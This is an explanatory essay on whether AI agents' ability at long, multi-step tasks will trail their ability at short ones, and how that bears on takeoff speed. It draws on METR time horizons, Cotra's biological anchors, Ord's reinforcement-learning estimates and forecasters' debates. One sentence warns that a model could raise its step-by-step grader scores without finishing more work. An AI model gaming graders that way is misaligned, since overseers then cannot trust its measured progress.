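# Will AI's ability to carry out long tasks lag behind its ability at short ones, and what would that mean for takeoff speed?

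## Background: long tasks, AI agents and takeoff speed

AI systems can do many jobs that take a skilled person minutes, but far fewer that take weeks. The difference is clearest in software. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), includes a test task that involves fixing a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation. A skilled person needs about nine minutes for it, and a job of that size is well within the reach of current systems. But nobody can yet leave an AI system alone to run the whole simulation project for a month and count on a finished product, because requirements change and a design decision from the first week may turn out in the third to have been wrong.

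Researchers disagree about how long this gap will last. Some argue that the ability to carry out long projects will arrive late because it is hard to train. Others expect it to follow quickly from skill at short tasks. The dispute matters for takeoff speed, roughly how fast AI goes from being useful to being overwhelmingly powerful.

### Language models and agents

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece (a token) at a time. Most of its knowledge comes from pretraining, in which developers have the model predict each next token in an enormous body of existing writing and code. They use the error in each prediction to adjust the model's internal numbers so that its predictions improve.

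Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the developers adjust the model to make the kinds of behaviour that scored well more likely. Much depends on how easily the attempts can be scored. A program can usually judge the result of an easy-to-check task correctly, cheaply and quickly, for example by running a set of tests on code. A plan for a new company is harder to check because there is no such test, or the test takes years.

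A language model on its own only answers prompts. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as opening a file or running a command, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) call this software the harness in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks. They report that the harness, rather than the model, often limits how long a task an agent can complete. The same model in a better harness completes longer tasks. This complicates any argument that starts from the cost of training, because ordinary software engineering may supply some of the missing ability.

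### What makes a task long

Long-horizon agency is the ability to pursue a goal through many dependent steps, keeping track of the situation and correcting mistakes, without a person directing the work. A task is long in this sense only if its steps depend on one another. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, gives the example of a thousand maths problems that take an hour each. Solving them all is a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could share the work. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

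AI agents tend to fail at long tasks. In 2025, METR's summary of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* described agents as struggling to string actions together more than they lacked the skill for single steps. A year later, Chen and colleagues listed similar failures: an agent loses track of an earlier decision, declares a half-finished job done, or drifts from the goal.

People often confuse long-horizon agency with task length, number of steps, context length and memory, but each of these can vary independently of the others.

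Task length, throughout what follows, means the time a skilled person needs for a task. It tends to rise with the number of steps, but the match is loose. David Rein, a co-author of the METR paper, gave an example on the podcast AXRP, in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. The task is to find two inputs for which a modified version of MD5, an old hashing algorithm, gives the same output. It takes a person a good while, though much of the difficulty lies in knowing the published attacks and understanding the algorithm well enough to adapt one. A model that already knew the attacks might finish in few actions. (Usage differs here: Chen and colleagues use a task's "horizon" for its number of steps, while METR's "time horizon" is in human time.)

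Context length is how much text a model can attend to at once. Searching ten million words for one sentence involves a great deal of text but takes almost no agency, and METR does not count it as a long task because many readers could divide the pages among them. A model with a short context can still do a long task if a harness summarises the work as it goes, though a summary may drop a detail that matters later.

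Memory is the whole system's ability to keep information from one step or session available in a later one. An assistant that stores a user's preferences between short, unrelated conversations has memory, though it never faces a long task. A model that starts every session blank has practically no memory, even if its context window is very large. Continual learning requires lasting improvement from experience gained while doing the work, as when a new employee becomes good at the job, and not just stored information.

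### How a time horizon is estimated

The usual measure of progress on long tasks is METR's time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR estimates that the model succeeds in 50% of its attempts, and its 80% horizon is the length at which METR estimates that it succeeds in 80%.

To make the estimate, Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks range from choices that take seconds, such as picking which of four files is a shell script, to jobs of around thirty hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length, which keeps one very slow worker from dominating the figure. For 21 tasks they used their own estimates instead. AI agents then attempted the same tasks, about eight times each, and a program scored the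 results. Where a task allowed partial credit, the researchers counted any score below a threshold set at human performance as a failure.

Average success falls as tasks get longer, and it falls roughly in step with the logarithm of human time, so that going from one minute to ten costs about as much as going from one hour to ten. For each model the researchers therefore fitted a logistic curve to success against the logarithm of task length. It can take this form:

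p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which p is one half), and β sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the chance of success is 80% on a task a quarter as long as the horizon, one in three on a task twice as long, and one in eleven on a task ten times as long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, came close to this pattern, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes.

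Both figures come from the same two-parameter curve, so the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), written by one of the paper's main authors, warns that improving on hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon, because it flattens the fitted curve. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), reasonable alternative curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. By then the suite had grown to about 230 tasks, but none was longer than 30 hours, well short of a month of work (about 167 working hours).

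A time horizon measures the size of a task by how long it takes a person, not by how long the AI runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a person can safely hand over every task shorter than two hours. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

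The measured length of a task also depends on who does it. METR's workers came to each task without background knowledge, like a new hire or a freelance contractor. When Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with the maintainers of METR's own code on a few real repairs, the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer. A task that METR counts as two hours long may therefore take only minutes for the person who would normally do it. The later version of the paper has a narrower title, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which describes the evidence more fairly.

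The time horizon gives an exact meaning to calendar lag, the time between AI reaching a given success rate on short tasks and reaching the same rate on long ones. If the horizon doubles at a constant pace, the lag is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings between the two task lengths. Going from one hour to 167 hours takes about 7.4 doublings. That is a little over four years at the 212-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues measured for 2019 to 2025, or about two years at the 104-day doubling time they found for models released in 2024. Some lag would therefore exist even if nothing special obstructed long tasks, so the claim that long-horizon agency will come late has to mean more than that a lag exists.

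### Takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how fast AI capability or its effects grow between two stated milestones. Estimates of it depend heavily on which milestones a writer picks.

The classic definition of takeoff speed comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). It is based on the time from AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as a person at intellectual work in general) to superintelligence, which far exceeds human ability. According to Daniel Kokotajlo's summary for the research group AI Impacts, Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days.

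In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra objects that both endpoints are hard to define. She prefers to look at how fast physical technology would advance if AI could do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. Her measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, each calendar year would then bring. On the fast view, full automation of AI research (AI doing all the work that improves AI) leads within months to vastly superhuman systems, which then produce centuries' worth of technology in months or less. On the slow view, the feedback loop also needs automated factories and laboratories, so the same transformation takes years. Many sceptics expect no takeoff at all.

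In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling takeoff "slow" if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Even a slow takeoff would be fast by today's standards, since doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now. Kokotajlo went through estimates of world output reaching far back into prehistory and found only two apparent cases in which output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled in four times as many. Both were before 3000 BC, and the evidence for the earlier one comes from very sparse records. A takeoff too fast to meet Christiano's definition of slow would therefore be nearly unprecedented.

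A takeoff can be slow by the capability test but fast by the economic test. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes a hypothetical case in which AI improves gradually but makes up so little of the economy that it barely affects world output until it is almost transformative.

Even one forecaster's estimate of takeoff speed depends on the starting point. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson gives about even odds that it will take less than three years to get from AI that could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to AI that could do all of them. When he measures from 20% to 100% of the tasks in AI research instead, his probability drops to about 30%. He expects that when the first period begins, AI will already be able to do a larger share of the tasks in AI research than in the rest of the economy, which shortens that period.

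When takeoff starts is a separate matter from how steep it is. *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that readers take "slow" to mean "a long way off", when the term usually refers to a smooth curve. A smooth takeoff may well begin sooner, since AI starts contributing to AI development earlier. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* makes the stronger claim that the "slow" curve is higher at every point when the two are drawn on one chart. Takeoff could also be both late and steep. One commenter on the LessWrong post imagines that superintelligence needs 10^34 computing operations and the first transformative AI needs 3 × 10^33, in which case both would arrive late, perhaps only a year apart.

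Writers who distinguish the wait before takeoff from the speed of takeoff still disagree about how the two are related, so a long wait is poor evidence that takeoff will be slow. Cotra expects that a slower takeoff would probably follow a longer wait. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a slow takeoff is more likely if the wait is short.

### The argument in four premises

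The case for expecting a lag in long-horizon agency to slow takeoff runs as follows.

1. Training on long tasks is costly. Each attempt takes a lot of time and computation, and a single verdict at the end gives little guidance about which of many steps went wrong.
2. Skill at short tasks does not carry over enough. A model that is excellent at one-hour jobs does not thereby become competent at one-month jobs.
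3. So long-horizon agency comes late, well after AI has mastered short tasks.
4. So takeoff is slower than it would be if both abilities arrived together.

Strictly speaking, the last two are conclusions. The idea behind the first predates today's agents. Cotra's forecasting model includes a quantity called effective horizon length, which is how much experience a system must process to get one useful training signal. The second concerns the distance between what Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, calls t-AGI at different values of t. A t-AGI is a system that, on most cognitive tasks, beats most human experts who are given time t. The step to the third also assumes that no easier route exists, which the argument tends to leave unstated. Better harnesses or memory might supply part of what training does not.

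People who accept the first three steps still disagree about the fourth. If long-horizon agency is the last ability AI lacks, computing power and skill at short tasks will keep growing until it arrives, and its arrival could then cause a sudden jump. Astral Codex Ten describes a similar fast takeoff, in which one key insight takes AI from far below human level to human level or beyond without gradual progress in between. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster and writer on AI, holds a view close to the third step. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he argues that jobs depend on judgment and context learned at work, which current systems cannot acquire, and he puts real AGI a decade or two away. But he also thinks people underestimate what it will do once it comes, because billions of such systems could copy and merge what each of them learns. Patel does not say that the change would be sudden,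 but his reasons for expecting a long wait do not imply that the effects would be mild. Skill at short tasks may also be enough to speed up AI research, in which case takeoff could begin before long-horizon agency arrives, and the faster research could shorten the lag.

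## Why training on long tasks is expensive

The best-known quantitative version of the premise that long tasks take more computation to train on predates today's agents. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, one whose effects would rival those of the Industrial Revolution. It uses the human brain as a rough guide to how much computation such a system would have to perform, hence the name. In its formula, the computation needed for training is directly proportional to a quantity closely related to task length.

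### The biological anchors formula

In simplified notation, the formula is:

training compute = F × H × N

F is the number of arithmetic operations the model performs per subjective second, which is the time it needs to process as much information as a person does in one second. A language model processes three or four words of text in a subjective second. N is the number of training samples. Cotra expected N to grow with model size as K × P^α, where P is the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). In one of her examples, K is 1,700 and α is 0.8, so a model ten times larger needs about six times as many samples.

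H, the effective horizon length, is how much data the model must process, on average, before one can tell with some confidence whether a small change to the model helped or hurt. This is Cotra's definition, as reproduced in *Beyond The Last Horizon*, a post by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. H grows when an action's consequences take a long time to play out, when reliable feedback is rare, or when luck plays a large part in the result. So H can differ from task length, but if the only feedback on a task comes at the end, H is at least as long as the attempt.

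Take a model that performs 10^15 operations per subjective second and needs 10^13 samples, both round numbers chosen for illustration.

| Effective horizon | In everyday units | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1 second | 10^28 |
| 10^4 seconds | just under 3 hours | 10^32 |
| 10^7 seconds | nearly 4 months | 10^35 |

Every row has the same model and number of samples, but the last row costs ten million times as much as the first. At 10^17 operations per dollar, a price that Cotra considered optimistic for 2020, the first row would cost $100 billion and the second row a quadrillion dollars, several times the world's annual economic output.

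Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years plausible. She split the possibilities into three ranges and gave each a probability. The probabilities below come from *Grokking bioanchors*, a summary by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

| Range | Effective horizon | Median horizon | Median training compute | Weight |
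|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10^31 | 15% |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long | 1.7 weeks to 32 years | about 1 year | 10^38 | 20% |

(Cotra's report gives the lower end of the long range as 8.8 hours, evidently a mistake, since she says all three ranges span a factor of a thousand. Epoch AI gives it as a million seconds.) The remaining 35% went to other estimates based on biology and to the chance that all the biology-based estimates were too low.

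She took the long range seriously because she thought a transformative system would have to pick up new skills about as efficiently as people do. Evolution presumably tuned that ability over generations lasting months or years, so it might take a similar stretch of experience to tell which of two nearly identical models learns better. She gave a smaller example, in which learning an unfamiliar video game takes an hour and a model with 3 billion parameters, running at 10^11 operations per second, is just large enough to learn new games as fast as a person. Training that model would take about 2 × 10^25 operations, which would have cost about $200 million in 2020, so she didn't find it surprising that nobody had done it.

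Training can mix long tasks with short ones, and H is an average over all the training samples. In the example above, if one sample in a hundred has a horizon of 10^7 seconds and the rest have a horizon of one second, the average is about 10^5 seconds and training takes 10^33 operations. Nearly all of that compute goes to the 1% of samples that are long. If only one sample in ten million is long, the average falls to two seconds, and adding the long samples only doubles the compute needed for the short ones. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* suggests estimating the compute for each phase of training separately, because a language model's pretraining has a horizon of one token and the reinforcement learning that follows has a longer one.

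The expense therefore depends mainly on how much long practice a model needs, and Cotra's figures for this vary widely with her assumptions. In one version, a fraction q of the data goes to the skills with the shortest horizon, the same fraction of what is left goes to the next shortest, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 4.4 years if q is 0.2 and 15 minutes if q is 0.8. She had one encouraging precedent, OpenAI's program for the video game Dota. A game lasts about 20 minutes, but the program learned to play well with a horizon of about two minutes, because its excellent moment-to-moment fighting made up for mediocre strategy.

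*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton et al., 2023) tested the effect of horizon length in a toy task built on a standard dataset of handwritten digits. Lengthening the horizon mostly changed the scaling law's multiplier and not its exponent, much as Cotra's formula assumes. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws*, which discusses the result, adds that compute requirements were lower than one would naively expect. But the experiment ignored sparse rewards, which would raise those requirements.

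The forecast that Cotra built on the formula has held up less well. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that she underestimated how fast effective compute would grow through more spending, cheaper chips and better algorithms, and she revised her timelines in 2022 in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*. Faster growth makes training at any given horizon affordable sooner, but it doesn't change how much more a long horizon costs than a short one.

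### How little a pass or fail can teach

In the simplest reinforcement learning on agent tasks, a program looks at the finished attempt and returns pass or fail. Information theory limits how much such a verdict can teach. If the chance of success is p, the average information in the result is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

The expected information from an attempt is one bit when p, the chance of success, is one half, and about 0.08 bits when p is 1%. At 1%, a success gives 6.6 bits, but 99 attempts in 100 fail, as expected, so it takes about a dozen attempts on average to gain one bit. Choosing tasks that the model nearly always passes does not help, since a 99% chance of success also gives 0.08 bits. The expression does not depend on the length of the attempt, so a month-long attempt yields no more information than a minute-long one with the same chance of success.

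Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, built a broader argument on this limit in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. In pretraining, a model learns from every token. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 could carry about 16 bits, though Ord puts the real figure at about 3 once the model predicts text well. In reinforcement learning on checkable problems, the model writes thousands of tokens before it gets a single verdict. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 12,000 tokens per problem on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, and its May 2025 version wrote about 23,000. At those lengths, the verdict provides less than 0.0001 bits per token.

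Training gives agents even less information per token. METR allowed OpenAI's o3 model about 16 million tokens per task, counting both input and output, and o3 reached 50% success on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. Ord guesses that about a million of those tokens were output. If so, training on such tasks would give less than one bit per million output tokens, compared with roughly three million bits from pretraining on the same number of tokens. He cites Steve Newman, who writes about AI, as saying that progress would be slow if a model had to work on a project for a month to learn a single bit.

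These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, as Ord says, and some bits are far more useful than others. The exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board contains many bits that nobody needs, whereas it almost always matters whether an attempt worked. A pretrained model also has much less left to learn. If it can already produce a thousand different approaches to a problem, picking the best one takes about ten bits in principle, since 2^10 is 1,024. Building those approaches from nothing would take vastly more. This is probably a large part of why reinforcement learning has worked so well despite the ratio. Ord instead attributes its success to teaching narrow skills in depth, and he expects the low information yield to show up as a lack of breadth in areas that developers did not train on.

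Partial credit raises the maximum amount of information that a model can get from each attempt. A score stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. Testing each milestone separately looks more promising. A project with forty milestones can then return up to forty bits, and the results also show roughly where things went wrong.

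### Finding the step that mattered

When an agent gets a single grade at the end of a task, the grade doesn't show which steps were responsible for it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Suppose an agent takes 500 steps to build a program that merges sales records, and the program fails because the agent misread the date format at step 40. The simplest training methods make all 500 steps a little less likely, including the 499 sound ones. The sound steps become more likely again only over many attempts, as training rewards the successful attempts that include them.

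The number of attempts needed to learn a task rises with the number of steps in it. If the result depends about equally on n independent choices, each choice accounts for about 1/n of the variation in results, and it takes roughly n times as many attempts to distinguish its effect from the noise of the others. Each attempt is also n steps long, so the total amount of training grows roughly as n², and a task with ten times as many steps takes about a hundred times as much training. *How do agents learn with horizon length, or time of tasks?*, a forum discussion, mentions that theoretical bounds for simple learning agents often contain a similar squared term, though in one of them the exponent is 1.5. In Cotra's formula, this extra noise would make H much larger than the length of the attempt.

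The usual remedy is to give feedback before the task ends, as parents do when they praise a child for brushing its teeth, a habit whose benefits appear decades later. In programming, some of this feedback is almost automatic, because developers can check whether code compiles and which tests it passes. For other work, they can train a second model as a grader to score individual steps. Cotra found this approach appealing in 2020 because, if judging an action takes a much smaller model than choosing one, a modest number of human judgements is enough to train the grader. The grader can then score the larger model as often as developers like.

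Chen and colleagues found researchers doing this in both training and evaluation, in every part of the field they surveyed. They also warn that the step-by-step scores used for training and those used for evaluation may rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress. If so, a model could improve on both without finishing any more work. A learned grader is only as good as the judgements it is based on, which is a serious limitation for work that people find hard to judge.

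Developers can also train a model to reach in one step an answer that would otherwise take long deliberation. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, searches through many possible continuations before it moves, and its training then teaches the network to pick the resulting move immediately. Cotra suggested doing the same with verbal reasoning, by chaining many short steps into a well-considered decision and then training the model to imitate that decision directly. Each round of training then has a short horizon, even though the problem seemed to need a long one. The method requires a way to tell whether the longer deliberation produced a better answer, which is available in a board game because the rules determine who wins, but a business plan has no such rules.

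### The limit on elapsed time

With enough hardware, a developer can do any amount of computation, but still has to wait for real-world results. Suppose each attempt at a task takes a week of real time. A developer can run a million attempts in parallel and estimate very precisely what worked. The improved model's attempts then take another week, so at most 52 rounds, each building on the last, fit into a year. Staggering the start dates allows more frequent updates, but each update then relies on attempts that an older version of the model began.

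*Q-learning is not yet scalable* estimates that a robot would need more than several months to gather as many real-world samples as developers use in reinforcement learning for a language model, with a person there day and night to reset it. Reusing old attempts helps a great deal, and a robot dog can learn to walk from scratch in 20 minutes that way. But according to the post, Q-learning, the most widely used method of this kind, is not yet ready for large-scale use.

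The limit is much looser for work done entirely on a computer, because task length is measured by how long a person would take, and agents work faster than people. If an agent works ten times as fast as a person, it finishes a 40-hour job in four hours and can do about 2,200 such jobs in succession in a year. Cotra relied on this speed for her long range. She expected the model to run thousands of steps per second, so that several subjective years might pass in a few hours, with people involved in only a tiny part of it. Running the model faster saves time but doesn't reduce the number of operations it performs.

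The training environment also has to keep pace with the agent. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* quotes Cotra's estimate that running a video game takes about as much computation as running the agent that plays it. If that holds for other simulated environments, simulation would only about double the computation needed. But the rules of a game are known exactly. A simulated customer or chemistry laboratory is useful for training only if it reacts as the real one would, and checking that requires real customers and experiments.

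### What recent results say about the cost

These costs have not yet stopped time horizons from growing, and growth seems to have sped up in 2024. METR, as quoted by the AI Futures Project, suggested that this happened because developers had begun using outcome-based reinforcement learning to train models for long sequences of actions. METR thought such training might even be more compute-efficient than pretraining as horizons lengthen. It also said the speed-up might be a one-time gain from the easiest improvements, in which case growth would slow again.

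*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) found that within two families of openly released models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Each doubling of the horizon therefore requires multiplying compute by roughly the same factor. In the paper's theoretical model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the horizon. The paper estimates that algorithms become about 3.5 times more efficient each year. At that rate, better algorithms alone would offset a tenfold rise in training cost in a little under two years, and the ten-million-fold rise in the worked example in about thirteen.

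Continued growth in reinforcement learning itself is more doubtful. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares two ways of improving OpenAI's reasoning models, using more reinforcement learning or more computation per answer. Matching the gain from 100 times as much computation per answer typically took 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Such increases were practical at first because developers started from a very low base, but Ord expects them to become impractical soon. The forum version of the essay, *How well does RL scale*, estimates that a gain comparable to the step from one GPT generation to the next would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning.

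Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that there is little data on scaling reinforcement learning and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast. The lack of data is a serious problem for the million-fold figure, which Ord reached by combining several rough estimates and himself called an educated guess. His comparison also comes from reasoning benchmarks, so it is only indirect evidence of the cost of training agents on projects that last weeks.

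### Long tasks and late feedback

A programmer might spend a month adding features to software that has a thorough set of tests. An investor might spend an afternoon deciding whether to fund a young company, and find out five years later whether the decision was right.

The programmer's task is long, so one complete attempt takes a lot of computation. But the tests return results every few minutes, and the model can learn from each of them. For most of the skills involved, the computation needed per useful signal is about the same as on short tasks. The exception is avoiding faults that no early test catches, such as a design choice that causes trouble only in the third week. Learning to avoid these requires attempts equivalent to at least three weeks of human work, and the trouble is hard to trace back to its source.

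The investor's task is short and each attempt costs almost nothing, but the result is not known for five years. Faster models and more hardware do not shorten that wait. Models can partly get around it by practising on past decisions whose results are already known. However, those records contain little information about companies that nobody funded, and less about a market that has changed since.

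The computation for a single attempt scales with the number of steps, and so, roughly, with task length. But how much a model learns per unit of computation, how hard it is to assign credit, and how long the wait is between rounds depend mostly on how soon reliable feedback arrives. Training is most expensive for long tasks that give no reliable feedback until the end. Founding a company nearly fits that description, but much of software engineering does not.

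## Whether skill at short tasks carries over to long ones

If a model can learn most of what long projects require by practising on short ones, developers will need very little long practice, and the resources it takes will hardly matter. The clearest dispute about this is in the comments on Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). Ngo expected AI to progress to longer tasks at a roughly steady pace, while Kokotajlo expected that once AI was good at half-hour tasks, it would soon manage much longer ones.

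### The t-AGI ladder

Ngo proposed replacing the single threshold of AGI with a scale called t-AGI. It compares an AI with human experts who are limited to time t, while the AI may take as long as it needs. He gave examples for each level of the scale.

| Time t | Examples of tasks at this level |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Recognising objects in a picture, answering trivia questions |
| 1 minute | Answering questions about a short text, looking up facts, blurring part of a photograph |
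| 1 hour | Sitting exams, writing short articles, diagnosing patients, giving legal opinions |
| 1 day | Negotiating a business deal, developing a new app, reviewing a scientific paper |
| 1 month | Founding a startup, supervising a large project, writing an operating system |
| 1 year | Basically everything |

The ladder stops at a year because people can almost always split longer projects, such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, into parts that can be done without understanding the whole. One commenter objected that becoming a surgeon takes more than a year, and that people would still have work if AI could do every existing profession but not learn a new one.

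Ngo expected any AI that matches experts at tasks of a given length to be far better than every human at tasks a hundred times shorter. On that view, the first AI to match experts over an eight-hour day would outclass everyone at five-minute tasks. He was therefore already assuming that ability at long tasks would lag considerably behind ability at short ones.

He had several reasons to think that coherence over time is hard. Evolution presumably selected strongly for it, yet people still struggle with it. Long training tasks also take more computation and more real time, as the previous section described. His remaining reason concerns transfer directly: the longer an episode lasts, the further a language model gets from anything it saw in training. By the thousandth step of a project, the model is working from a long record of its own actions, and a model that has only practised short tasks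 has never seen a record like that. (He also suspected that current architectures were badly suited to long tasks, but gave this little weight because he expected fixes.)

### A steady climb or an accelerating one

Kokotajlo asked when an AI agent would be able to string tasks together over several days about as coherently as a typical professional. Ngo called his answer "very haphazard". He took AI to be at one second in 2023, counted 10,000 seconds in a day (an eight-hour day actually has 28,800), and guessed at one factor of ten every 1.5 years. In symbols:

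years needed = 1.5 × log₁₀(t), with t in seconds.

At Ngo's rate of a factor of ten every 1.5 years, or a doubling about every 5.4 months, four factors of ten take six years. Going from one day to several brings the total to between six and seven years, which means 2029 or 2030. Ngo said he could be persuaded to double or halve the 1.5 years, so the total could be as low as three years or as high as fourteen.

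Kokotajlo thought progress would start slowly and then accelerate. He made a table of his and Ngo's predictions, in seconds, with a question mark over Ngo's column because he was guessing what Ngo expected.

| Year | Ngo (as Kokotajlo understood him) | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 5 |
| 2024 | 5 | 15 |
| 2025 | 25 | 100 |
| 2026 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 2027 | 500 | Infinity |
| 2029 | 10,000 | |
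| 2032 | 1,000,000 | |

These numbers refer to systems that can do nearly all relevant intellectual tasks up to the given length, so doing a single long task would not be enough.

The "infinity" can arrive within a finite time because each factor of ten takes less time than the one before. In Kokotajlo's column, a factor of ten takes about two years at first and about nine months by the end. Suppose the first takes two years and each later one takes 60% as long as the one before. Any number of factors of ten would then take less than 2 / (1 − 0.6) = 5 years in total.

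Kokotajlo expected this acceleration for two reasons. He thought that once AI systems were really good at all 2,000-second tasks, which take a person about 33 minutes, a little more scaling and tuning would make them good at much longer ones. He also expected such systems to automate part of AI research, which would bring the next increase sooner. Either could be true without the other. Faster growth in horizons would not by itself show that skill at short tasks carries over to long ones, because faster research would have the same effect.

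The first reason makes some sense. Someone who can run a two-week project well doesn't need a new set of skills to run a four-week one. They keep notes, check results and return to the plan in much the same way for both. If so, each doubling of task length requires fewer new skills than the last.

But some tasks become different tasks as they get longer. A critic of an earlier essay by Christiano pointed out that reducing reported crime over ten minutes has very little to do with reducing it over a year. Adding to someone's knowledge in ten minutes means telling them something, whereas over a year it might mean doing original research. The critic allowed that prediction may be an exception, since it is a similar task over short and long periods. Christiano thought it was a wide-open question how well such skills generalise.

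### How much long practice a model needs

Kokotajlo traced his disagreement with several other forecasters to one number, the computation needed to train a transformative AI with 2020 algorithms. His estimate was around 10^29 operations. He thought Cotra, Christiano and Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, had something like 10^36 in mind because they expected a model to need a lot of training on long tasks. He expected that training mostly on short tasks, then fine-tuning a little on long ones, would be enough. The two figures differ by a factor of ten million, which is also the ratio between the four-month and one-second horizons in the previous section's worked example.

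This was Kokotajlo's account of other people's views, and Cotra's had already shifted. In her 2022 update, she gave more weight to short-horizon training and considered the possibility that a transformative model would need about as much computation as a language model roughly the size of a brain. She thought developers would probably still add reinforcement learning, but with far less data than the original training used, which is close to Kokotajlo's recipe.

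Cotra had found no new evidence that skills at long tasks take little compute to train. She still thought that teaching a model to pick up unfamiliar skills efficiently might take many long episodes, but no longer thought that the first transformative systems would necessarily need this ability. Automating most of machine learning research and engineering might be enough to speed up AI progress enormously. Coding suited short-horizon training particularly well because there is so much code to learn from and finished code contains much of the reasoning behind it, whereas a paper about a biology experiment leaves out most of the thinking and failed attempts.

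Largely for this reason, she raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Her revision reduces the need for transfer but doesn't make it more likely, so a forecaster can accept her shorter timelines and still think that skill at short tasks carries over poorly.

She also said she would have been more persuaded that models can learn as people do if a model had trained on several video games and then learned to play an unfamiliar one decently within a few hours. A language model can translate a sentence after seeing two examples in its prompt, but she thought this was weak evidence of such learning, since a bilingual person would understand the request at once.

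### Work that can be judged on its own

Computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue in a LessWrong essay that AI's main advantage over people will be in short-term work, meaning work that people can evaluate on its own merits, such as a bridge design, a piece of software or a scientific paper. A company's strategy is long-term work in their sense because nobody can assess it with confidence until the company has carried it out.

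One of their reasons is that the distant future is hard to predict. A sophisticated weather model easily beats a simple rule of thumb a few days ahead, but its advantage shrinks at longer ranges and eventually disappears. They expect extra intelligence to bring similarly little benefit in long-range strategy.

Barak and Edelman also cite test scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. Men who became chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and future doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much. If fast information processing were the key to leadership, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%. This is weak evidence, because medical schools select students largely on academic results while boards look for many other qualities, so the gap may reflect how each profession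 recruits. The scores are also weak evidence about an AI system whose abilities lie far outside the human range.

Their other argument concerns training. If a reward comes only after many steps and any step can lead to a dead end, the useful signal may shrink exponentially with the number of steps. They conclude that developers will train powerful systems on short-term objectives. Nor do they expect these systems to make up the difference by learning on the job, because a worker takes in only about two million tokens a year. At that rate it would take half a million years to get through the trillion tokens on which they expected developers to train future models. (The essay says five million years, which is an arithmetical slip.)

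None of this is much evidence about task length. A month of programming to a clear specification is short-term work by Barak and Edelman's definition. Their claim is also about AI's advantage over people who have AI tools. An AI chief executive that was only as good as a human one would have no such advantage, but it would have long-horizon agency, and its owner could run thousands of copies.

In reply, Christiano agreed that AI has a comparative advantage in short, well-defined decisions. He called the shortage of long-range feedback a "headwind" for complex skills that developers can evaluate only over a long period. But he didn't think it was a strong argument against AI systems pursuing long-range goals, or against simple behaviour over long periods. A language model trained only to predict the next token still learns a good deal about how events unfold over months and years, so he expected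 that developers could quickly fine-tune a capable model to pursue distant goals.

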